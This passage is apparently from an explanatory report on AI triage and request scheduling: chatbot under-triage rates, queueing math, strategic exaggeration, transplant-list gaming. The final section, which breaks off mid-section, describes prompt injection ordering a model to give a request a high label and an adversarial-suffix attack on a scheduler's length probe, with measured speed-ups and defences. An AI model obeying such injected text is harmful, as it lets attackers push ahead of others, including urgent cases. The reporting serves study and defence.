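Later tests found fewer missed emergencies, though the rate varies with the model and the field of medicine. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). Their other 763 errors all overstated the urgency. When the right advice was an assessment within a week, they gave it only 19.6% of the time.

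The reasoning behind the 23 misses resembles that in the asthma case. The chatbots often identified severe deterioration but assigned a lower level because the patient had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. They reported high confidence for all 23 misses and for 95.6% of all answers, so a clinic that sent only low-confidence labels to a nurse for checking would have caught none of the misses.

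*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Newer releases are not always more accurate. When Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from the same family, overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for Gemini Pro and fell by about 5 points for Claude Sonnet. A clinic would have to measure how often its own model misses urgent cases in its own messages, and repeat the measurement after an update.

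### What a missed urgent patient costs

The clinic from the first section has one clinician, a load of 0.9 and a 20% share of urgent patients, who wait about 11 minutes under strict priority if every label is right. Suppose now that the model misses one urgent patient in four. High-labelled patients then make up 15% of arrivals instead of 20%, and r_high, the load they bring, falls from 0.18 to 0.135. The waits become

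W_high = 9 / (1 − 0.135) = 10.4 minutes

W_low = 9 / (0.865 × 0.1) = 104 minutes

average urgent wait = 0.75 × 10.4 + 0.25 × 104 = 34 minutes.

The average urgent wait has tripled to about 34 minutes, but hardly any urgent patients have a wait close to that average. Three in four still see the clinician after about 10 minutes, while the fourth is missed and waits about 104 minutes with patients who have sore throats or need prescriptions renewed. Each additional percentage point of urgent patients missed adds about 0.9 minutes to the average urgent wait.

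Over-triage is cheaper for urgent patients. If the model catches every urgent case but also gives a high label to 40% of routine ones, 52% of all patients join the fast line, and the wait there rises only from 11 to 17 minutes. A clinic might therefore accept many false alarms in exchange for fewer misses:

| Labels | Urgent patients with a high label | Urgent patients the model missed | All urgent patients | All patients |
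|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 11 min | – | 11 min | 90 min |
| 25% of urgent patients missed | 10 min | 104 min | 34 min | 90 min |
| 40% of routine patients labelled high | 17 min | – | 17 min | 90 min |
| 5% of urgent missed, 40% of routine labelled high | 17 min | 166 min | 24 min | 90 min |

The last row is better on average than the second because far fewer urgent patients are missed. But cautious labelling makes each remaining miss more dangerous, since so many routine patients now go ahead of the missed urgent patients that they wait an hour longer than before. Routine patients with correct labels also wait 166 minutes.

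How much misclassification delays urgent patients depends heavily on how busy the clinic is. At a load of 0.5, missing a quarter of urgent patients raises their average wait by about one minute instead of 23, because even the routine line is short. A model that seemed harmless during a quiet trial could therefore cause long delays for urgent patients in a busy winter, even with the same error rate.

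The figures assume that missed patients stay in line and nobody corrects the label. In practice, some would get worse and write again, and others would go to a hospital.

The average wait over all patients, which is the number a clinic manager is most likely to watch, shows none of this. It is 90 minutes in every row because the order of service only moves waiting time from one patient to another. When the model misses a quarter of the urgent cases, the average wait for patients labelled urgent falls slightly, from 11.0 to 10.4 minutes, because the fast line is shorter. Each routine patient also saves about six minutes, so fewer of them will complain. To see the harm, the clinic has to group waits by how urgent patients really were, which means finding out the true urgency of those it labelled low.

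### Urgency labels on a language-model server

Wrong labels have a similar effect on a server that answers requests. *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* (Hua, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a server designed for settings such as emergency medical services, where one request may concern a cardiac arrest and the next a minor rash. A small language model reads each request and assigns one of five urgency levels, modelled on a scale that emergency departments use. A second small model predicts the length of the answer. The server takes the most urgent requests first and, within each level, those with the least work remaining.

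Unlike the clinician, this server can interrupt a job. When its memory fills up, it removes the intermediate results of the requests labeled least urgent and sometimes has to recompute them later. A request with too low a label can therefore lose progress as well as its place in line.

In simulations, Hua and colleagues raised the urgency model's error rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured waiting time in seconds per token of the answer. The wait rose 3.5-fold at the most urgent level, from 0.02 to 0.07 seconds, and 7.3-fold at the next level, from 0.03 to 0.22. The average over all requests fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.12, because low-urgency requests were mistakenly moved ahead. An operator who tracked only this average would have mistaken the higher error rate for a small improvement.

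The upper end of that range is more a stress test than a forecast. "Error rate" here combines the share of requests with a wrong label and the average distance between the predicted and true levels, divided by the number of levels. Even random guessing among five levels would be wrong only 80% of the time. The largest possible miss is four levels out of five, a distance of 0.8, so a value of 0.9 can't literally apply to both measures.

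Errors in predicting length harmed urgent requests much less. When Hua and colleagues raised the length predictor's error rate over the same range, the wait at the most urgent level stayed at about 0.01 seconds per token, while the wait at the least urgent level rose from 0.30 to 0.33.

A slow classifier can also delay urgent requests. When the urgency model handled requests one at a time and took a second for each instead of a thousandth of a second, the most urgent requests waited 0.37 seconds per token instead of 0.01. An operator who replaced the small classifier with a slower, more accurate one could make urgent requests wait longer, because the classifier has to label every request before the server can put the urgent ones first.

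### Scheduling with unreliable labels

Strict priority treats every high label as correct. A scheduler can do better if it accounts for how often its classifier makes each kind of mistake. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, work out how to do this for a social media platform where human reviewers check comments that an automatic filter couldn't clear. The platform assigns comments to reviewers at random, so each reviewer has a separate queue. A classifier predicts whether a comment is toxic, but only the reviewer finds out for certain.

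The classifier's habits go into a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label. Suppose 100 comments arrive, 20 of them toxic:

| | Labelled toxic | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 15 | 5 |
| Truly harmless | 8 | 72 |

The scheduler gives each label an index and serves the oldest comment under the label with the highest one:

index = (reviews per hour for that label) × (cost of one more minute's delay for its oldest comment).

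This extends the rule from the first section, cost per minute divided by service time, to cases where the cost per minute rises as a comment waits. Lee and colleagues assume it rises because a toxic comment can spread. In their two-class example, a delay of t minutes costs c × t² / 2, with c = 15 for a toxic comment and c = 1 for a harmless one. The cost per minute after t minutes is therefore c × t. For simplicity, we assume all reviews take equally long, so only the cost per minute matters.

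The naive version of the rule treats the labels as correct. It uses a weight of 15 for comments labelled toxic and 1 for comments labelled harmless. A comment labelled harmless then gets its turn only when it has waited 15 times as long as the oldest one labelled toxic, and this also applies to the five toxic comments mislabelled as harmless.

The corrected rule replaces each weight with the average cost of the comments that actually carry the label:

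weight = sum over true classes of (probability of the class, given the label) × (its cost).

For comments labelled toxic, this average is (15 × 15 + 8 × 1) / 23 = 10.1, and for those labelled harmless it is (5 × 15 + 72 × 1) / 77 = 1.9. A comment labelled harmless now gets its turn once it has waited about 5 times as long as the oldest comment labelled toxic. The scheduler still can't identify the five toxic comments among the 77 labelled harmless, but it shortens the wait for all 77.

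Lee and colleagues prove that, as load approaches 1, no scheduler given only the labels can achieve a lower total cost than the corrected rule. They also simulated the rule on real online comments, sorted into ten classes by whether the comment was toxic and which demographic group it mentioned. The corrected rule closed about 30% of the gap between the naive rule and an ideal scheduler given every comment's true class. It also beat schedulers trained by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and error), including the best of 672 configurations.

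The correction helps much less in the two-class example, where it lowers the total cost by only about 2% under Lee and colleagues' formulas for a queue near full load. Most of the loss comes from the five toxic comments hidden among the harmless ones, and only a better classifier can find those.

"Better" doesn't have to mean more accurate. With equal review times, the same theory makes the cost under the corrected rule proportional to

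1 / (sum over labels of n² / D),

where n is the number of comments with a label and D is the sum of their true costs. With perfect labels the sum is 20² / 300 + 80² / 80 = 81.3. With the classifier above it is 23² / 233 + 77² / 147 = 42.6, so the queue costs 81.3 / 42.6 = 1.91 times as much. The table compares that classifier with two others.

| Toxic comments caught (of 20) | Harmless comments flagged (of 80) | Accuracy | Queue cost (perfect labels = 1) |
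|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 89% | 2.30 |
| 15 | 8 | 87% | 1.91 |
| 19 | 16 | 83% | 1.41 |

The most accurate classifier produces the queue with the greatest weighted delay. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a missed toxic comment waits a long time, and its delay is weighted 15 times as heavily as a harmless comment's. A harmless comment mislabeled as toxic only makes the fast line a little longer. Harmless comments are also four times as common as toxic ones, so a classifier can gain accuracy by rarely flagging anything.

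Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, but half of its vignettes were emergencies, which the models were best at recognising. The same models would probably be less accurate in a clinic with mostly routine patients.

Lee and colleagues found the same disconnect between accuracy and cost when they generated 500 confusion matrices at random. Among classifiers with the same accuracy, in the range of 75% to 85%, the cost relative to perfect labels could differ by 30 to 80 percentage points. Their real classifiers also showed that a high mean accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one class. The classifier with the highest mean, 88%, was right only 55% of the time on its worst class, while two others with a mean of 84% were right 67% and 68% of the time on theirs.

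The differences shrink in less extreme conditions. When Lee and colleagues simulated small two-class queues, choosing a classifier by its predicted queue cost saved only about 1% to 4% compared with choosing it by accuracy measures that already weighted the classes by cost or frequency. They attributed the small savings to queues that were less congested than the theory assumes. The method would therefore help a platform with a permanent backlog more than one with spare reviewers, which would gain little.

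The corrected rule depends on an accurate confusion matrix. A clinic that follows up only high-labelled messages can't estimate how often urgent patients are labelled low, because it never checks the low-labelled messages. If routine patients later learn to exaggerate, the scheduler will also keep giving the high label the same weight even though it has become weaker evidence of urgency.

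## People who describe their case to win priority

In 2017 health officials in north-west London planned to test a symptom checker made by Babylon, a company that sold online doctors' appointments. The app asked patients about their symptoms and advised them to see a general practitioner (GP), visit a pharmacy or look after themselves. The officials hoped it would free up GPs by reassuring people who didn't need one. But in focus groups, some people said they would use the app to get an appointment sooner, and participants warned that others might game it. According to The Independent's *GP patients expected to overplay symptoms on NHS chatbot*, the officials decided that this "significantly reduced the intended benefit" and dropped the plan.

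An early version of the officials' report said the test had gone ahead. Babylon called that report misleading and said no pilot had taken place. The only evidence is therefore what people said they would do, which doesn't show how many would have exaggerated or whether this would have worked on the app.

### What patients do at the front door

Evidence from newer AI triage doesn't fill this gap. In general practice, the only evidence that people game it is still what they say they intend to do. English general practices received 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, up from about 2.7 million two years earlier, though AI did not sort all of them. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals, and the three set in primary care relied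 on invented cases or interviews. A national evaluation should finish by the end of January 2027, and its protocol, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), lists people's unpredictable behaviour among the open problems.

Researchers have seen more of this behaviour when humans do the sorting. For *Choreographing Triage*, Brenman, Spitters and colleagues (2026) spent about 600 hours observing three English medical practices, two of which put every request through an online form that a doctor then read. Patients described learning to signal urgency with phrases such as "complex patient" or "severe mental illness", and with the photos they attached. Some may have been describing a real need in words that worked, but the doctors still became wary. One read a graphic account of vomiting blood as an attempt to find out what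 would make a doctor call back. If the account was true, the doctor doubted that patient because other people had exaggerated.

Emergency doctors in South Africa described clearer cases. Pather, Mash and van Hoving (2025), in *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, interviewed 20 senior clinicians at 15 facilities, where nurses sort patients by colour. Some patients had worked out that reporting chest pain, collapse, palpitations or shortness of breath would move them from green (routine) to yellow or orange. At one hospital, green patients often waited 16 hours or more and orange patients two to four. Doctors usually noticed that the complaint didn't match the colour, but found it easier to treat the patient than to argue. Nurses also sometimes gave a higher colour to relatives and acquaintances. Using a model to assign the colours would end that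 favouritism, but the model would still depend on patients' own accounts of symptoms such as chest pain.

These are clinicians' recollections, so they can't show how common the behaviour is. Patients also submit urgent problems as non-urgent requests. After English practices had to widen online access in October 2025, GPs told Pulse, a magazine for the profession, that patients were typing urgent symptoms such as rectal bleeding into the box for administrative questions.

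### A rule that people can respond to

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their inputs, at a cost, to get a better result. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it up as a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule. Each person then looks at the rule and decides whether to change the features it uses, such as the symptoms in a message. Someone with true features x picks the features y that maximise

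f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is the result the rule gives, +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a person who would otherwise be rejected changes features only if that costs less than 2. The designer wants the results to match people's original features, and therefore has to choose the rule by working out how everyone will respond to it.

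Hardt and colleagues describe a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. The school can raise the required number until only families who already had plenty of books will bother to buy the rest. When the cost of a change is the difference in price between two states, as with books, an efficient algorithm can get as close as the designer likes to the best achievable accuracy. For arbitrary costs, even getting near the best is computationally intractable in general. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, the algorithm beat a standard classifier even with rough estimates of spammers' costs and only a little gaming.

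Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, use an example that transfers easily to the clinic. Suppose a model scores messages from 1 to 100, and patients whose honest message would score 50 or more are truly urgent. A high label is worth 1 to a patient, and each point of exaggeration costs a third of that. Patients will then add one or two points if this gets them a high label, but not three, because three would cost as much as the label is worth. If ten patients a month have each honest score, the clinic's choice of cut-off has these effects:

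| Cut-off | Routine patients who exaggerate their way in | Urgent patients who must exaggerate to get in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 (scores 48 and 49) | 0 |
| 51 | 10 (score 49) | 10 (score 50) |
| 52 | 0 | 20 (scores 50 and 51) |

A cut-off of 52 labels every patient correctly only if urgent patients exaggerate too. No routine patient finds it worth adding three points, but urgent patients near the line need to add one or two. If half of the 20 urgent patients near the line describe their symptoms truthfully, the clinic's defence against exaggerators puts ten urgent patients in the slow line. Braverman and Garg call the effort that qualified people spend on clearing a raised bar the "cost of strategy". Truthful patients don't make that effort, but they wait longer.

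The clinic should probably favour the lower cut-off, because over-triage delays urgent patients much less than under-triage does. The doctor who discounted the account of vomiting blood was in effect raising the cut-off, perhaps without weighing these delays.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, let people choose between faking a qualification and acquiring it, as when a student can cheat or study. A firm that anticipates this sets a stricter threshold, which can persuade unqualified people to improve. A clinic can't expect this benefit, because patients would have to become more ill to truly qualify for an urgent appointment. At best, a strict rule might encourage them to measure their temperature before writing.

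### Exaggeration in the clinic queue

In these models the value of acceptance is fixed. In a queue, it depends on what other patients do. The clinic has a load of 0.9, and 20% of its patients are urgent. Suppose the model labels all of them high, along with every routine patient who exaggerates. If x is the share of routine patients who do so, the load labelled high is 0.18 + 0.72x, and the formulas for strict priority give

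W_high = 9 / (0.82 − 0.72x)

W_low = 10 × W_high.

The saving from exaggerating is the difference between the two, 9 × W_high, or 81 / (0.82 − 0.72x) minutes.

| Routine patients who exaggerate | Wait with a high label | Wait with a low label | Saving from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 min | 110 min | 99 min |
| A quarter | 14 min | 141 min | 127 min |
| Half | 20 min | 196 min | 176 min |
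| Three quarters | 32 min | 321 min | 289 min |
| All | 90 min | 900 min | 810 min |

A lone exaggerator saves about 99 minutes. This advantage grows as others copy the trick, even though the fast line gets more crowded, because each new exaggerator slows the low-labelled line ten times as much as the fast one. When half of the routine patients exaggerate, only a third of the patients labelled high are urgent, and honest routine patients wait more than three hours. When all of them exaggerate, the label carries no information and everybody waits 90 minutes, as they would under first-come-first-served. If a single patient stayed honest while everyone else exaggerated, that patient would face the 900-minute wait in the last row, and a clinic that closes in the evening would not see them at all.

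Whether patients exaggerate depends on whether this saving outweighs the drawbacks for them, which may include guilt, the trouble of learning what to write and the risk that a doctor will notice. We can measure these drawbacks as the number of extra minutes a patient would wait to avoid exaggerating. Suppose this is 150 minutes for every routine patient. Exaggerating saves 99 minutes when all the others are honest, which is too little for anyone to start, and 810 minutes when all the others exaggerate, which is enough to keep everyone doing it. Both outcomes are stable, and a clinic could end up in either one with the same patients, model and drawbacks.

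The tipping point between them is the share at which the saving equals the cost:

81 / (0.82 − 0.72x) = 150, which gives x = 0.39.

If 30% of routine patients exaggerate, they save 134 minutes each, which is too little to make exaggerating worthwhile, and the habit dies out. If 50% do, they save 176 minutes each, and the rest have a reason to exaggerate too. A newspaper article or a popular post about which words work could push the share of routine patients who exaggerate at a clinic above the 39% threshold for a few weeks, and the exaggeration could then continue after people had forgotten what they read.

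If the deterrent to exaggerating is between 99 and 810 minutes, universal honesty and universal exaggeration are both stable. Below 99, honesty can't last because the first patient to exaggerate gains, and above 810, exaggeration can't last even if everyone does it. An audit with a penalty could strengthen the deterrent, but the clinic would need a much larger penalty to end widespread exaggeration than to prevent it. For example, a deterrent of 150 minutes would keep honest patients honest, but once all of them exaggerate, only a deterrent above 810 would make them stop.

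Urgent patients lose most in the exaggerating outcome, because their wait rises from 11 to 90 minutes. Routine patients wait 20 minutes less than they would if everyone were honest, but only by exaggerating. If exaggerating is less of a burden to them than 20 minutes of waiting, they gain as a group and urgent patients lose. If the burden is equivalent to between 20 and 99 minutes of waiting, each routine patient exaggerates, although all of them would be better off if none did. The average wait over all patients again does not reflect the change, but the share of high labels rises from 20% to 100%, which the clinic can measure without knowing who was telling the truth.

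Exaggeration also makes the model's ordinary mistakes more dangerous. If half of the routine patients exaggerate and the model misses a quarter of the urgent patients, the average wait for urgent patients rises from 34 to 58 minutes, and those it misses wait about three hours.

These savings depend on the clinic being busy. At a load of 0.5, a patient who exaggerates alone saves less than six minutes, and the saving never exceeds ten minutes however many others do the same. As with misclassification, a trial during a quiet month could miss the problem. The calculation also assumes that exaggeration always works and that patients know roughly how long the waits are. Real patients know less, which probably makes them slower to start exaggerating, and some would refuse to lie however much time it saved.

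### When exaggerating is easier for some patients

A patient who writes fluent English and has a nurse in the family can find the right words more easily than one who needs a translator. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) extends the strategic classification model to two groups, one of which can always change its features at least as easily as the other. The designer knows how hard these changes are for each group but must use the same rule for everyone. Hu and colleagues prove that, unless one rule happens to suit both groups, any sensible cut-off wrongly accepts some people from the group that can change its features more easily and wrongly rejects some from the other.

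In the scoring example, suppose the burden of exaggerating by one point is still a third of the label's value for fluent patients, but equals the full value for patients who need a translator, who therefore never exaggerate. The best cut-off is 52 for the fluent group and 50 for the translated group. If the clinic uses 52 for everyone, it turns away urgent translated patients with scores of 50 and 51. If it uses 50, it admits fluent patients whose true scores are 48 and 49, who are not urgent. At 51, it wrongly admits fluent patients with a true score of 49 and wrongly rejects translated patients with a score of 50. No cut-off in this range mistakenly favours a translated patient over a fluent one.

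Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the designer. This can happen in the clinic. Suppose it starts with a cut-off of 50 to avoid missing urgent patients, then pays for a service that makes exaggerating as easy for translated patients as for fluent ones. It can now raise the cut-off to 52 and label everyone correctly. Urgent patients in both groups with scores of 50 and 51, who used to get a high label for an honest message, must now exaggerate to get one. The fluent patients at 48 and 49 lose their high labels. The clinic's labels are more accurate, but no patient is better off. Help that makes an honest message clearer, such as a better translation, is different because it improves the evidence itself.

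When some patients find exaggerating easier than others do, they can get ahead of the rest or lead them to exaggerate too. Suppose half of the routine patients are articulate and would exaggerate to save more than 50 minutes of waiting, while the other half would do so only to save more than 200. The articulate half will exaggerate even when nobody else does. That raises the time saved by exaggerating to 176 minutes, which is still too little to persuade the others, so the articulate half wait 20 minutes and the other routine patients wait 196. If the reluctant half's threshold were 150 minutes instead, they would stay honest if everyone else did, but they would exaggerate once the articulate half had started, and everyone would wait 90 minutes.

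### Secret rules, published rules and noise

The clinic could refuse to tell patients how its model works. Patients would then have to guess which words matter, which makes exaggeration harder. But Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. A program that submits thousands of test messages could work out the rule far faster than patients comparing notes. Some regulations also require organisations to explain their decisions. Even so, Hardt and colleagues accept that some applications may need secrecy to achieve good accuracy.

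In a clinic, a secret rule may also widen the inequality that Hu and colleagues analysed, in which some people can game a rule more easily than others, because leaks reach some patients first, presumably those with medical friends or time to search. Secrecy also keeps honest patients from learning what a doctor would want to hear, such as how long the pain has lasted. The patients whom Brenman and colleagues met had learned which phrases to use even though they could not see how the online system made its decisions. A reasonable compromise is to publish which facts a message should contain but not how much weight each carries, though patients will gradually learn something about the weights too.

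Another approach is to publish the rule but make its result partly random. A sharp cut-off rewards small exaggerations because one extra point can turn a certain low label into a certain high one. If the chance of a high label rises gradually with the score, an extra point buys only a little more chance. In the scoring example, where a point costs a third of the label's value, the clinic could use these chances:

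| Honest score | Chance of a high label |
|---|---|
| 48 or less | 0 |
| 49 | 1/3 |
| 50 | 2/3 |
| 51 or more | 1 |

Under the random rule, each extra point adds at most a third to the chance of a high label, which is no more than the effort of claiming that point is worth, so nobody gains by exaggerating. With ten patients at each score, the clinic mislabels about seven patients a month, roughly half of them routine and half urgent. The cut-off of 52 produces no errors if everyone exaggerates optimally, but 20 urgent patients then put in effort worth ten high labels in total. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort of qualified people, and the random rule is more efficient by that measure. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about the effort exaggeration takes, some rule that gives nobody a reason to exaggerate always achieves the highest efficiency.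 The random rule also protects truthful patients, since only about three urgent patients miss out, compared with ten under the cut-off when half of the urgent patients near it won't exaggerate.

There are serious objections to using such a rule in medicine. Two patients with identical messages could get different labels. This may be illegal in some settings, and a clinic would find it hard to explain to the family of the patient who waited. The clinic would also be tempted to break the rule, because once every patient writes honestly, it can get perfect labels that day by dropping the randomness and using a sharp cut-off of 50. When patients notice, they start exaggerating again. Braverman and Garg show that this temptation exists for every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one, so the clinic benefits only if it can commit to keeping the randomness.

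They suggest giving the designer noisier information, because it can't exploit details it never receives. In their examples, the right amount of noise can make labels equally accurate for two groups when one finds gaming harder than the other, and sometimes more accurate overall. The examples use one feature and chosen numbers, so they show only that noise can help. In a triage queue, noise would also push some urgent patients into the slow line, so a clinic would need strong evidence of gaming before adding it. The idea suits decisions where mistakes do less harm, such as which of two language models answers a question.

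Hiding the result of a random draw doesn't always help the designer. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) builds on a result by Ahmadi and colleagues for designers who keep learning from a stream of people and draw a rule at random for each one. If people must respond without knowing which rule the designer drew, the designer's extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, can grow in proportion to the number of people. If the designer reveals the rule first, the extra mistakes can be kept to a slower rate of growth. This model differs from Braverman and Garg's in that the designer doesn't know the best rule at the start, but the result is a reason not to assume that more secrecy means less gaming.

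### Transplant waiting lists

Organ transplantation offers better evidence than online triage, because transplant systems have long used a score or status to allocate scarce organs, and registries record what happened. Hospitals usually make the claim on a patient's behalf. Until 1 March 2002, American transplant centres could move patients up the waiting list for livers by putting them in intensive care. A reform then removed intensive care and other subjective factors from the rule. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) found that the use of intensive care afterwards fell most steeply in areas with several transplant centres.

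If doctors had put patients in intensive care only for medical reasons, a change to the waiting list should have made little difference, and the number of local centres would have had no obvious reason to matter. Competition may explain why they did. If a centre with no local rivals exaggerates one patient's condition, it mostly delays its own other patients, while a centre with rivals may get a liver that would have gone to a rival's patient. In an earlier version from 2009, Snyder linked highly competitive markets to a greater willingness to misrepresent how ill patients were. The comparison covers whole areas, so it can't identify which patients didn't need intensive care. Centres apparently used intensive care to raise patients' priority even though it is expensive and much harder to produce than a sentence in an online form.

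The reform followed the principle that a rule should rely on facts that are hard to alter. The American system for allocating donor hearts has tried to do the same since October 2018. It ranks adults in six statuses, and most patients can enter the highest ones only if objective measurements show that their heart is not pumping enough blood to the body. But no list of measurements fits every patient, so a transplant centre can request an exception by arguing that its patient's need is as urgent as that of patients who meet the criteria.

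The 2018 change was meant partly to make exceptions less common, but they rose to about 30–40% of listings, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*. Regional review boards approve more than 95% of requests, and centres win most appeals against denials. Patients with exceptions also die less often while waiting than patients who meet the standard criteria, as one would expect if centres were overstating urgency. However, *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023) notes that studies of the top two statuses have reached conflicting results about the risk to patients with exceptions. Some of these patients are surely as ill as their doctors claim, and the high approval rate could mean either that boards are lenient or that most requests are sound.

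The timing of the reviews is easier to judge. A patient moves up as soon as the centre submits the request, and the board examines it later. A fuller account of the same research, *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, covers 11,508 adults for whom 138 centres requested exceptions between October 2018 and May 2025. The boards typically received a request three days after the patient had moved up. By then many patients already had a new heart:

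| Outcome of the requests | Patients | Transplanted before the board received the request |
|---|---|---|
| Never denied | 10,595 | 2,833 (26.7%) |
| Denied at least once | 913 | 174 (19.1%) |
| All | 11,508 | 3,007 (26.1%) |

The 174 patients in the middle row had already received their transplants when the board refused their requests, so the refusals came too late to matter. They make up only 1.5% of patients with exception requests, and some may have been as urgent as their centres said. But a centre risks little by requesting an exception if it expects the board to approve almost everything and knows that a quarter of its patients will have their transplant before the board sees the file.

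## Text engineered to mislead the model

A claimant can leave the facts of a case alone and add text that changes how the model reads them. This differs from giving the model false evidence, as a patient does when she reports chest pain she doesn't have. The added text may be a string of words that looks like nonsense to a person but shifts the model's estimate. It may also be an order to give the request a high label. Placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction is called prompt injection. A nurse would ignore both kinds of text, because neither shows how ill the patient is.

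### From predicted length to priority

The research scheduler TRAIL serves requests with short expected answers first. While a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. TRAIL averages one layer's numbers over the whole prompt and passes the result to a probe, a small network that has learned to predict answer lengths. The probe assigns a probability to each of several length ranges, and the forecast is

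predicted length = sum over ranges of (probability of the range × typical length in that range).

Suppose there are three ranges, with typical lengths of 50, 200 and 500 tokens. If the probe gives them probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, the forecast is 5 + 60 + 300 = 365 tokens. If something in the prompt shifts the probabilities to 90%, 10% and 0%, the forecast drops to 65 tokens and the request goes ahead of every request with a longer forecast, even though its answer may still run to 365 tokens.

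Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026), in *Jumping the Line*, tested whether users could cause such a shift on purpose. An automated search chose 20 tokens to add to the end of each request, aiming for the lowest possible forecast. The search needed full access to the inner workings of both the language model and the probe, which an outside customer would normally have only if the operator used openly published versions of both.

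The table shows the average fall in the forecast for two sets of requests, Alpaca (single instructions) and UltraChat (opening messages of conversations). The last column shows how often a language model judge preferred the answer over a reference answer, without and with the added text.

| Model | Fall in forecast, Alpaca | Fall in forecast, UltraChat | Answers preferred to the reference, Alpaca |
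|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 83.4% | 25.3% | 84% → 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.3% | 32.7% | 80.5% → 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.6% | 25.4% | 89% → 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 6.9% | 93.5% → 63% |

The attack worked much better on Alpaca, which also supplied the probe's training data. On UltraChat, the median drop in the forecasts for Qwen was only 0.6%.

The probe's forecasts were also poor without an attack. It was trained on the dataset's reference answers, which are much shorter than the ones these models write. For Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, it forecast about 105 tokens on average for answers that ran to more than 400, and it ranked requests by answer length only slightly better than chance. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the lengths of Llama's own answers, and this one ranked new requests quite accurately. The attack was just as effective against it, cutting its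 average forecast from 416 tokens to 48, while the answers still averaged 346.

### How much time the attack saved

Dai and colleagues measured the effect on a working queue by running TRAIL with Llama-3-8B on a single processor. They used five workloads, each with 20 ordinary requests and 5 attacking ones, and ran each workload with and without the added text, keeping the order and planned arrival times the same. When the server could process 16 requests at once, the attacking requests finished 1.53 times faster on average and moved up about four and a half places out of 25. When it could process 64 at once, they finished 1.33 times faster.

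The average completion time of the ordinary requests hardly changed, but 43% of them finished later than before when there were 16 slots. The 95th percentile of the slowdown was 1.45, so the worst-affected 5% took at least 45% longer.

The 64-slot result is odd, because all 25 requests could run at the same time and there was almost no queue to jump. Most of the explanation is that the added text also made the model write shorter answers. Dai and colleagues separated the two effects in another set of runs:

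| What changed for the attacking requests | Speed-up, 16 slots | Speed-up, 64 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Added text and false forecast | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| Added text, original forecast | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| Original text, false forecast | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Added text and false forecast, every answer 512 tokens long | 1.05 | 1.00 |

With 16 slots, the false forecast alone made requests finish about 10% faster, but with 64 slots it made no difference. So the headline figure of 1.53 greatly overstates the false label's effect. The estimates are rough, since each is an average over five small workloads and most of their 95% confidence intervals include zero speed-up.

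But a false label could also bring little benefit in this experiment, because the 25 requests were due within a quarter of a second and, with 16 slots, at most nine had to wait at any time. As in the clinic, a false label could help much more on a server with a constant backlog, which these workloads didn't reproduce.

TRAIL also updates its forecast while the model writes, which reduces the attacker's advantage. Among requests whose answers reached 256 tokens, the gap between the original and attacked forecasts shrank from 95 tokens at the start to 20 at token 256.

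The loss of quality makes the attack unattractive to anyone who wants a good answer. Shorter answers can't explain the loss for Llama-3-8B, whose answers in the quality test were almost as long as before (448 tokens instead of 455). Stopping the search early to get a milder attack made the answers even worse. Performance on multiple-choice questions declined less, with accuracy falling by at most 3.5 percentage points for three of the models and by 9 for Mistral.

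A user in a hurry could simply ask for a brief answer. Two such instructions cut the average length to 345 and 315 tokens, and the judge preferred 90.5% of the answers to the reference, more than without any instruction. Dai and colleagues didn't time these requests, but shorter answers account for much of the attack's speed-up, so asking for brevity would probably give much of the same benefit. Asking for brevity isn't proxy gaming, because it actually makes the job smaller.

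An attacker without access to the operator's model could try building the text using another model. Text built for Llama-3-8B cut Mistral-7B's forecasts by 59% on average, compared with 75% for text built for Mistral itself. Text built for Mistral cut Llama's forecasts by only 25%. These tests measured forecasts and answer lengths but did not measure places in a queue.

### Floors and groups

An operator can make small forecasts less valuable. A prediction floor raises every forecast below a minimum to that minimum. Grouping rounds each forecast up to the next multiple of a fixed number, so that with groups of 128 tokens, forecasts of 15 and 105 both become 128 and the requests tie. Dai and colleagues tested both with 16 slots:

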